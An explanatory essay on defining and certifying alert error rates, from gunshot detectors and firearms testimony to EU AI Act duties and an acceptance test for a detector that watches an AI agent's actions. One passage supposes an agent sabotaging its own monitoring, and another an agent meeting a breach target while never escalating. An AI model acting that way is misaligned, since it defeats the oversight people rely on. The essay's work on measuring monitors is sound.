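If 10% of alerts were false and the police reported one in twenty of those false alerts, the published rate would be 0.5%. Edgeworth tested whether the results depended on how readily police departments report errors, and concluded that they did not. But a comparison between departments cannot reveal errors that none of them can recognise. Officers who arrive at an empty street usually can't tell whether they are too late or the noise was a firework. A gunshot that the microphones miss also counts as an error only if somebody reports it.

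Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, counted the alerts that led to evidence of a gun crime. Of 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, officers recorded an outcome for 41,830. They found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The Inspector General concluded that alerts rarely produced such evidence. ShotSpotter replied that the report did not show that its alerts were wrong, because people can fire a gun and leave nothing for the police to find.

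Both were right about what they had measured. The 9.1% is a minimum for the share of alerts that were real gunshots, and the company's figure is close to a maximum. A reader who concludes from the 9.1% that 91% of the alerts were false mistakes the minimum for the actual share, as the company did with its near-maximum.

Police in New York could neither confirm nor rule out most of the alerts they responded to in June 2023. A 2024 audit by the city's Comptroller reports that, of 940 alerts, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not decide about 771.

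| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |
| Left out | 122 ÷ 169 | 72% |
| All correct | 893 ÷ 940 | 95% |

The middle figure is valid only if the unresolved alerts contain the same share of real gunshots as the resolved ones. The shares may differ, because it is easier to confirm a shooting that leaves casings or a wounded person than to establish that an alert came from a firework.

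The Comptroller used the 13% to argue that the system wasted officers' time. The figure is relevant to workload, since officers found nothing on most calls. But the company had still met its contractual target of 90% in almost every borough, because the target concerned missed shootings.

### "Inconclusive" answers in court

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can answer yes, no or "inconclusive", and courts have argued over how "inconclusive" answers affect the error rate.

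Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, gave test sets to 218 examiners at American laboratories. These were the answers:

| | Same gun | Inconclusive | Different guns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases really from the same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Cases really from different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

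A false positive here is a claim that two cartridge cases came from the same gun when they did not, which could help to convict an innocent person. Baldwin and colleagues divided the 22 false positives by all 2,178 comparisons of different guns and got 1.0%. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, reviewing the study in 2016, left out the 735 inconclusive answers, divided by the remaining 1,443 and got 1.5%. If the inconclusive answers also counted as errors, the rate would be 34.8% of all 2,178 comparisons.

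Under the first method, examiners can lower their error rate by avoiding decisions. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero, since those answers count in the denominator but never as errors. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science*, argue that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake when the evidence was good enough for a decision. Examiners who know they are taking a test may also choose "inconclusive" more often than they would at work, to be safe.

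Weller and Morris defended the usual practice in a published reply. Some guns leave poor marks, and an examiner who says so has made no false statement. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to rule out a gun on fine marks alone, so "inconclusive" may be the answer the rules require. Counting all 735 as errors would then penalize examiners for being careful.

The 34.8% is therefore not a rate of wrongful matches, and quoting it as one misleads a jury. But quoting only the 1.0% leaves out that examiners failed to rule out the wrong gun in more than a third of comparisons. This matters to a defendant whose gun did not fire the shot, because an inconclusive answer deprives him of evidence in his favour.

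The table also shows that an "inconclusive" answer was evidence that the guns were different. Examiners gave it in 33.7% of comparisons of different guns and in only 1.0% of comparisons of the same gun. By the odds formula for alerts, this answer multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 33 in this study. If the same pattern holds in real cases, a jury that took "inconclusive" to mean "no information either way" would underestimate how far it favoured the defendant.

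In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland considered how to treat inconclusive answers. It held, by four votes to three, that the trial court should not have let an examiner testify without qualification that the bullets came from the defendant's gun.

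## What must a requirement or certificate state?

The Maryland judges had to decide after the trial what conclusions an error rate could support. A buyer or regulator can avoid such disputes by stating in the requirement what the error rate means.

Suppose a contract demands a "false-alarm rate below 5%", without naming a denominator. Whether our detector passes depends on how we read the clause.

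| Reading of the clause | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-critical actions with an alert | 1% | Pass |
| Share of harmless 100-action sessions with an alert, if errors are independent | 63% | Fail |
| Share of alerts that are false, in real use | 91.7% | Fail |
| Share of alerts that are false, in a test where half the actions are critical | 1.1% | Pass |

The last two rows use the same denominator, but our detector passes in one and fails in the other. When the limit is on the share of alerts that are false, the detector passes any test in which at least 17.4% of the actions are critical, and the supplier often chooses the test. Such a limit therefore needs to state the prevalence of critical actions.

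Choosing the false-positive rate removes that problem but leaves a worse one, because a detector can pass while missing most or all critical actions. A program that never alerts has a false-positive rate of zero. A program that flags 4% of actions at random also passes, and it catches only 4% of the critical ones. If a busy agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a detector could raise almost 500 false alerts daily and still pass. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 42 hours.

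### What European law asks for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article doesn't specify a metric or denominator, so the provider chooses them. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. A provider could declare that our detector is 98.99% accurate, and the provider of a program that never alerts could declare 99.9%. A regulator might object that the second program lacks the "appropriate" level of accuracy that the article also requires, but the declared figure wouldn't show that the program detects nothing.

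*Article 13* is a little more specific. The instructions must give the accuracy against which the provider tested the system and which users can expect, "including its metrics". A predictive value can differ greatly between testing and use. Ours is 98.9% in a balanced test and 8.3% in use. I read the article as requiring a provider who declares a predictive value to include the one expected in use, which the provider can't calculate without an expected prevalence. *Recital 74*, which explains the purpose of these rules, supports this reading by urging providers to keep performance information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

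Article 14, on human oversight, sets no error rate for the tools that support it. The duty to declare accuracy is in another article and covers the high-risk system, so a company that buys a separate detector to watch that system may get no declared figures for the detector unless the contract requires them. Gaube and colleagues treat an automated warning system as an optional part of an oversight arrangement and judge the whole arrangement by how much it reduces harm.

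None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" published on 24 July, amended the Act and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission has requested standards on accuracy and human oversight, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Portail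 Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists the standards on transparency, human oversight and the accuracy of computer-vision systems as still in development. So no harmonised standard on accuracy exists yet that could specify a denominator.

To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies writing the standards, decided that a draft with a positive result in consultation can skip the final vote. They then leave comments from the consultation for the next edition. The first edition could therefore fail to name a denominator even if somebody pointed out the omission during the consultation.

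### What the technical standard defines

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), an international technical specification, defines the denominators: all negative samples for the "false positive rate", all positive samples for "recall" (the detection rate), and all samples classified as positive for "precision". It lists "false alarm" as a synonym for a single false positive, not for any rate. A contract can therefore rely on the specification for the denominator of a "false positive rate", but not of a "false-alarm rate".

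The specification leaves the choice of metric to the evaluator, and a "sample" can be an action, a session or a face. Its rules on testing are stricter, requiring that the test data not overlap with the training data and that developers not use the test set to adjust the model's settings.

It also recommends test data that represent the system's intended use. If one action in 1,000 is critical, a sample that matches this ratio needs about 299,000 actions to include 299 critical ones. The test can be much smaller if it samples critical and non-critical actions separately, estimates the detection rate from the first group and the false-positive rate from the second, and then accounts for prevalence. Each group still has to resemble the real cases of its kind.

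ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), which became a registered draft on 29 May and would be a full international standard.

### A target for precision alone

Naming the denominator doesn't help if the requirement uses the wrong measure or only one of the two it needs. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that specifies what an AI agent may do, what it must refuse and when it must escalate to a person. Its example for a medical triage assistant sets a target of 90% over 30 days for "escalation precision", the share of escalations that clinicians later judge warranted.

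The definition is clear, and we could check it from the records. But neither of the example's two performance targets is a detection rate. The other target is a median time of 15 minutes for a clinician to take over and review a case. Suppose two assistants each handle 10,000 patients in 30 days, and 500 of each assistant's patients need a clinician.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
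| Patients escalated | 100 | 900 |
| Escalations that were warranted | 95 | 475 |
| Escalation precision | 95% (pass) | 53% (fail) |
| Patients missed | 405 | 25 |
| Detection rate | 19% | 95% |

Under this target, the assistant that misses 405 patients passes and B, which misses only 25, fails. B leads to 425 unnecessary reviews, about 14 a day, but most hospitals would surely accept that to reach 380 more patients who need a clinician.

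Mavračić could answer that the card has other protections. The assistant must escalate whenever it detects a warning sign, is missing a patient's vital sign or has a confidence score below 0.8, and a recommendation made without vital signs counts as a critical failure. These rules help when the assistant detects a problem, but not when it wrongly classifies a patient as routine with high confidence. They can also conflict with the target, because escalating every patient with a missing reading may produce many escalations that clinicians consider unnecessary. Someone under pressure to reach 90% could then be tempted to loosen the rules.

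The paper's banking example has a different weakness. Its target is that at most 1% of payment attempts end in a policy breach. If only 0.5% of payments called for escalation, an agent that let all of those through would meet the target with a breach rate of 0.5%. Separate rules treat the most serious breaches, such as a payment to a sanctioned person, as automatic failures, but the percentage alone would not show that the agent never escalated anything.

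Both cards are illustrations in a research paper, not rules that a hospital or bank has adopted, and both would be easy to fix. Mavračić already proposes stress tests that give the agent synthetic cases and check whether it escalates them. Those tests could measure a detection rate, and the card has a section for such targets.

### Fields that specify alerts more tightly

Airport security standards have long required both rates. The American government certifies machines that scan checked bags for explosives against a minimum detection rate, a maximum rate of alarms on harmless bags and a minimum speed. A machine therefore can't pass by flagging every bag or none. The weakness is that the government classifies the required rates, so outsiders can't check them.

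Under ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in refineries and chemical plants, about six alarms per operator per hour is likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most a person can manage. If one person handled our detector's 109 daily alerts in an eight-hour shift, they would get 13.6 an hour. The comparison is rough because a plant alarm may take seconds to understand, while we have assumed five minutes for each alert. At five minutes each, even 12 alerts an hour would fill the whole shift. The benchmark includes both real and false alarms but not events that raise no alarm, so it can limit the workload but can't replace a detection rate.

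Medicine has the best model for reporting. Under STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should publish the full two-by-two table and the rates with their confidence intervals. They should also state whether they chose the threshold in advance, how they handled indeterminate results, how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and what other conditions the remaining patients had. For AI alerts, the equivalent of those last two items is reporting ambiguous critical cases and hard negatives. STARD sets no minimum performance, so a study of a poor test can comply fully.

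### What AI developers' figures include

Anthropic's evaluation of the Claude Code classifier would satisfy much of that checklist. It gives both rates, the unit, and the size and source of each sample, so a reader can estimate the intervals.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A regulator who had required only a "false-alarm rate below 5%" might accept that figure without learning either conditional rate.

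The company's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes the seeded test of five transcripts. The share of flags that the second stage removed can't be used as the corresponding rate for harmless transcripts, because the removed flags may include real alerts. A buyer also couldn't use these figures to compare the three systems, because one counts actions, another sessions and the third transcripts.

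### A complete statement

We can now replace the clause. Suppose a company wants a detector for the agent in our example, which performs 10,000 actions a day in sessions of 100. Its reviewers can read at most 125 alerts a day, and it can tolerate missing 15% of critical actions. The new clause might read:

*Before an action runs, the detector must alert on at least 85% of critical actions, and on at least 70% of those taken from logged incidents. It may alert on at most 1.15% of non-critical actions. The test must support each limit with 95% confidence.*

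The 1.15% comes from the reviewers' capacity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, ten actions a day are critical. If the detector caught all of them, reviewers could still handle 115 alerts on the 9,990 harmless actions, and 115 ÷ 9,990 is 1.15%.

With a separate limit for logged incidents, a supplier can't pass by doing well only on easy synthetic cases. This limit is lower because real incidents are often more ambiguous and the company has fewer of them.

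A certificate then has to record what the testers did and found. The figures here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of critical | The action could delete data, disclose it or disable logging, and the user did not authorise it. Two reviewers apply written rules without seeing the detector's output. |
| Unit of decision | One action. A chain of commands counts as one. |
| Time window | The alert must come before the action runs. A later alert is a miss. |
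| Detector and threshold | Version 2.1 at a score of 0.62, fixed before the test |
| Critical cases | 450 of 500 alerted in time: 82 of 100 logged incidents and 368 of 400 seeded cases |
| Non-critical cases | 200 of 19,982 alerted: 100 of 400 hard negatives and 100 of 19,582 others |
| Source of the non-critical cases | One action from each of the agent's last 20,000 sessions |
| Detection rate | 90%, and at least 87.5% with 95% confidence |
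| False-positive rate | 1.0%, and at most 1.12% with 95% confidence |
| Unresolved cases | Five alerts that reviewers could not settle, counted as false |
| Expected prevalence | 0.1%, or ten critical actions a day |
| Expected workload | 109 alerts a day, nine of them real, taking about nine hours at five minutes each |
| Next measurement | In six months, or sooner if the agent's model or tools, the detector or the threshold changes |

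The expected predictive value, 8.3%, follows from the other entries.

### The acceptance test, step by step

The company first writes its definition of "critical", then assembles the 500 critical cases. It withholds the cases from the supplier until the supplier has fixed the detector's version and threshold, so that the supplier can't tune the detector to the test.

The detector alerts on 462 of the 500 cases, but 12 of those alerts come after the action has run. Those 12 count as misses because they fall outside the time window, which lowers the detection rate from 92.4% to 90%. If the true rate were 87.5%, the detector would catch 450 or more of the 500 cases only about 5% of the time, so the company can claim a rate of at least 87.5%, which is above the required 85%.

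The logged incidents need their own calculation. Catching 82 of 100 supports a rate of at least 74%, which passes the 70% limit but would have failed the 85% limit that the pooled result passed. The rate was 82% on the logged incidents and 92% on the seeded cases, so the overall 90% depends on the mix of cases, which the company chose.

For the false-positive rate, the testers draw one action from each of the agent's 20,000 sessions over the last 200 days, to avoid clustering. The detector alerts on 218 of these actions. Reviewers judge 18 alerts real and 195 false, and can't settle five. The company had decided beforehand to count unresolved alerts against the detector, so it records 200 false alerts. It treats the actions without an alert as non-critical, so it divides by 19,982, which is all the sampled actions except the 18 with real alerts. The rate is 1.00%, and its upper limit of 1.12%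 is just below the permitted 1.15%.

The detector passes the tests for all three limits. A detector that broke any one of the limits would have had at most about a 5% chance of passing all three tests, because it would have had to pass the test for that limit by chance.

However, the supplier has some reason to object to the sample size. A detector with a true false-positive rate of exactly 1% would pass that part of the test only about two times in three, because it fails if chance produces slightly more false alerts than expected. With 50,000 independent actions, it would pass about 95% of the time. Before the test, the two sides can agree on a larger sample or a wider margin between expected performance and the limit.

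The prevalence is the least certain entry. The testers estimated it by dividing the 18 real alerts by the detection rate, which gives 20 critical actions in 20,000, or 0.1%. With so few real alerts, the true figure could be from about 0.06% to 0.16%. The predictive value would then be between 5% and 13%, but the workload would hardly change, at 105 to 114 alerts a day.

After the detector goes live, the daily number of alerts is an easy way to spot that the certificate may be out of date. If alerts are independent, the count will seldom fall below 78 or rise above 140 by chance, though the normal range would be wider if alerts were clustered. A count outside the range is a good reason to measure again before six months have passed, but it doesn't show which rate has changed. A normal count is weaker evidence that the certificate still holds, because a detector that stopped catching critical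 actions altogether would produce only nine fewer alerts a day.

### Are critical events too rare for this?

For ordinary dangerous actions, testers can seed cases, as airports do with explosives, so a supplier has little ground to object that nobody can collect 500 examples of such a rare event. The number of cases required depends on the claim rather than on how often the actions occur. As shown earlier, 59 independent cases without a miss are enough to support a detection rate of 95%.

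The objection is stronger for events with no precedent. If no agent has yet tried to sabotage its own monitoring in a particular way, testers have to imagine how it would do so, and their seeded cases may not resemble real attempts. Adding more seeded cases would narrow the interval but wouldn't make them more realistic. The certificate should limit its claim to the test results, for example "caught 280 of 300 seeded sabotage attempts of the following six kinds", and leave the detection rate for real attempts blank.

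A small sample can also support a modest claim. The 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's evaluation are enough to check a requirement of 70% but not one of 90%, so nobody has yet shown that the detector would meet a regulator's requirement of 90%.

A certificate can state the workload and the predictive value even when prevalence is uncertain. The uncertainty hardly affects the workload, and the certificate can give the predictive value for more than one prevalence.

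### Could one cost-weighted score replace the two rates?

An economist might prefer to combine the errors into one number. If a miss costs M and a false alert costs C, then

expected cost per action = p × (1 − d) × M + (1 − p) × f × C.

This improves on accuracy, which treats M and C as equal, and it is the right calculation for an operator choosing between two detectors. The alternative detector from earlier has a 99% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate. Over 100,000 actions, it prevents nine more misses than our detector and raises 8,991 more false alerts, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than 999 false alerts.

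But that answer applies to only one operator. If 1% of actions were critical instead of 0.1%, the alternative would be better whenever a miss was more than 99 times as bad as a false alert. A bank and a software company could have the same prevalence and still disagree about M. A certificate with a single score would build in someone else's prevalence and judgment of how bad a miss is.

The score also weights every false alert equally. But the 20th alert of the day may take five minutes to handle, while the 130th may delay a real alert until the next day. A workload limit accounts for this better than a constant C.

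Finally, many pairs of rates produce the same score, so a reader can't recover the detection rate from the score. Anyone who has both rates can calculate the score using their own prevalence and costs. A certificate can include a score in addition to the two rates if it also states the values of p, M and C used to calculate it.
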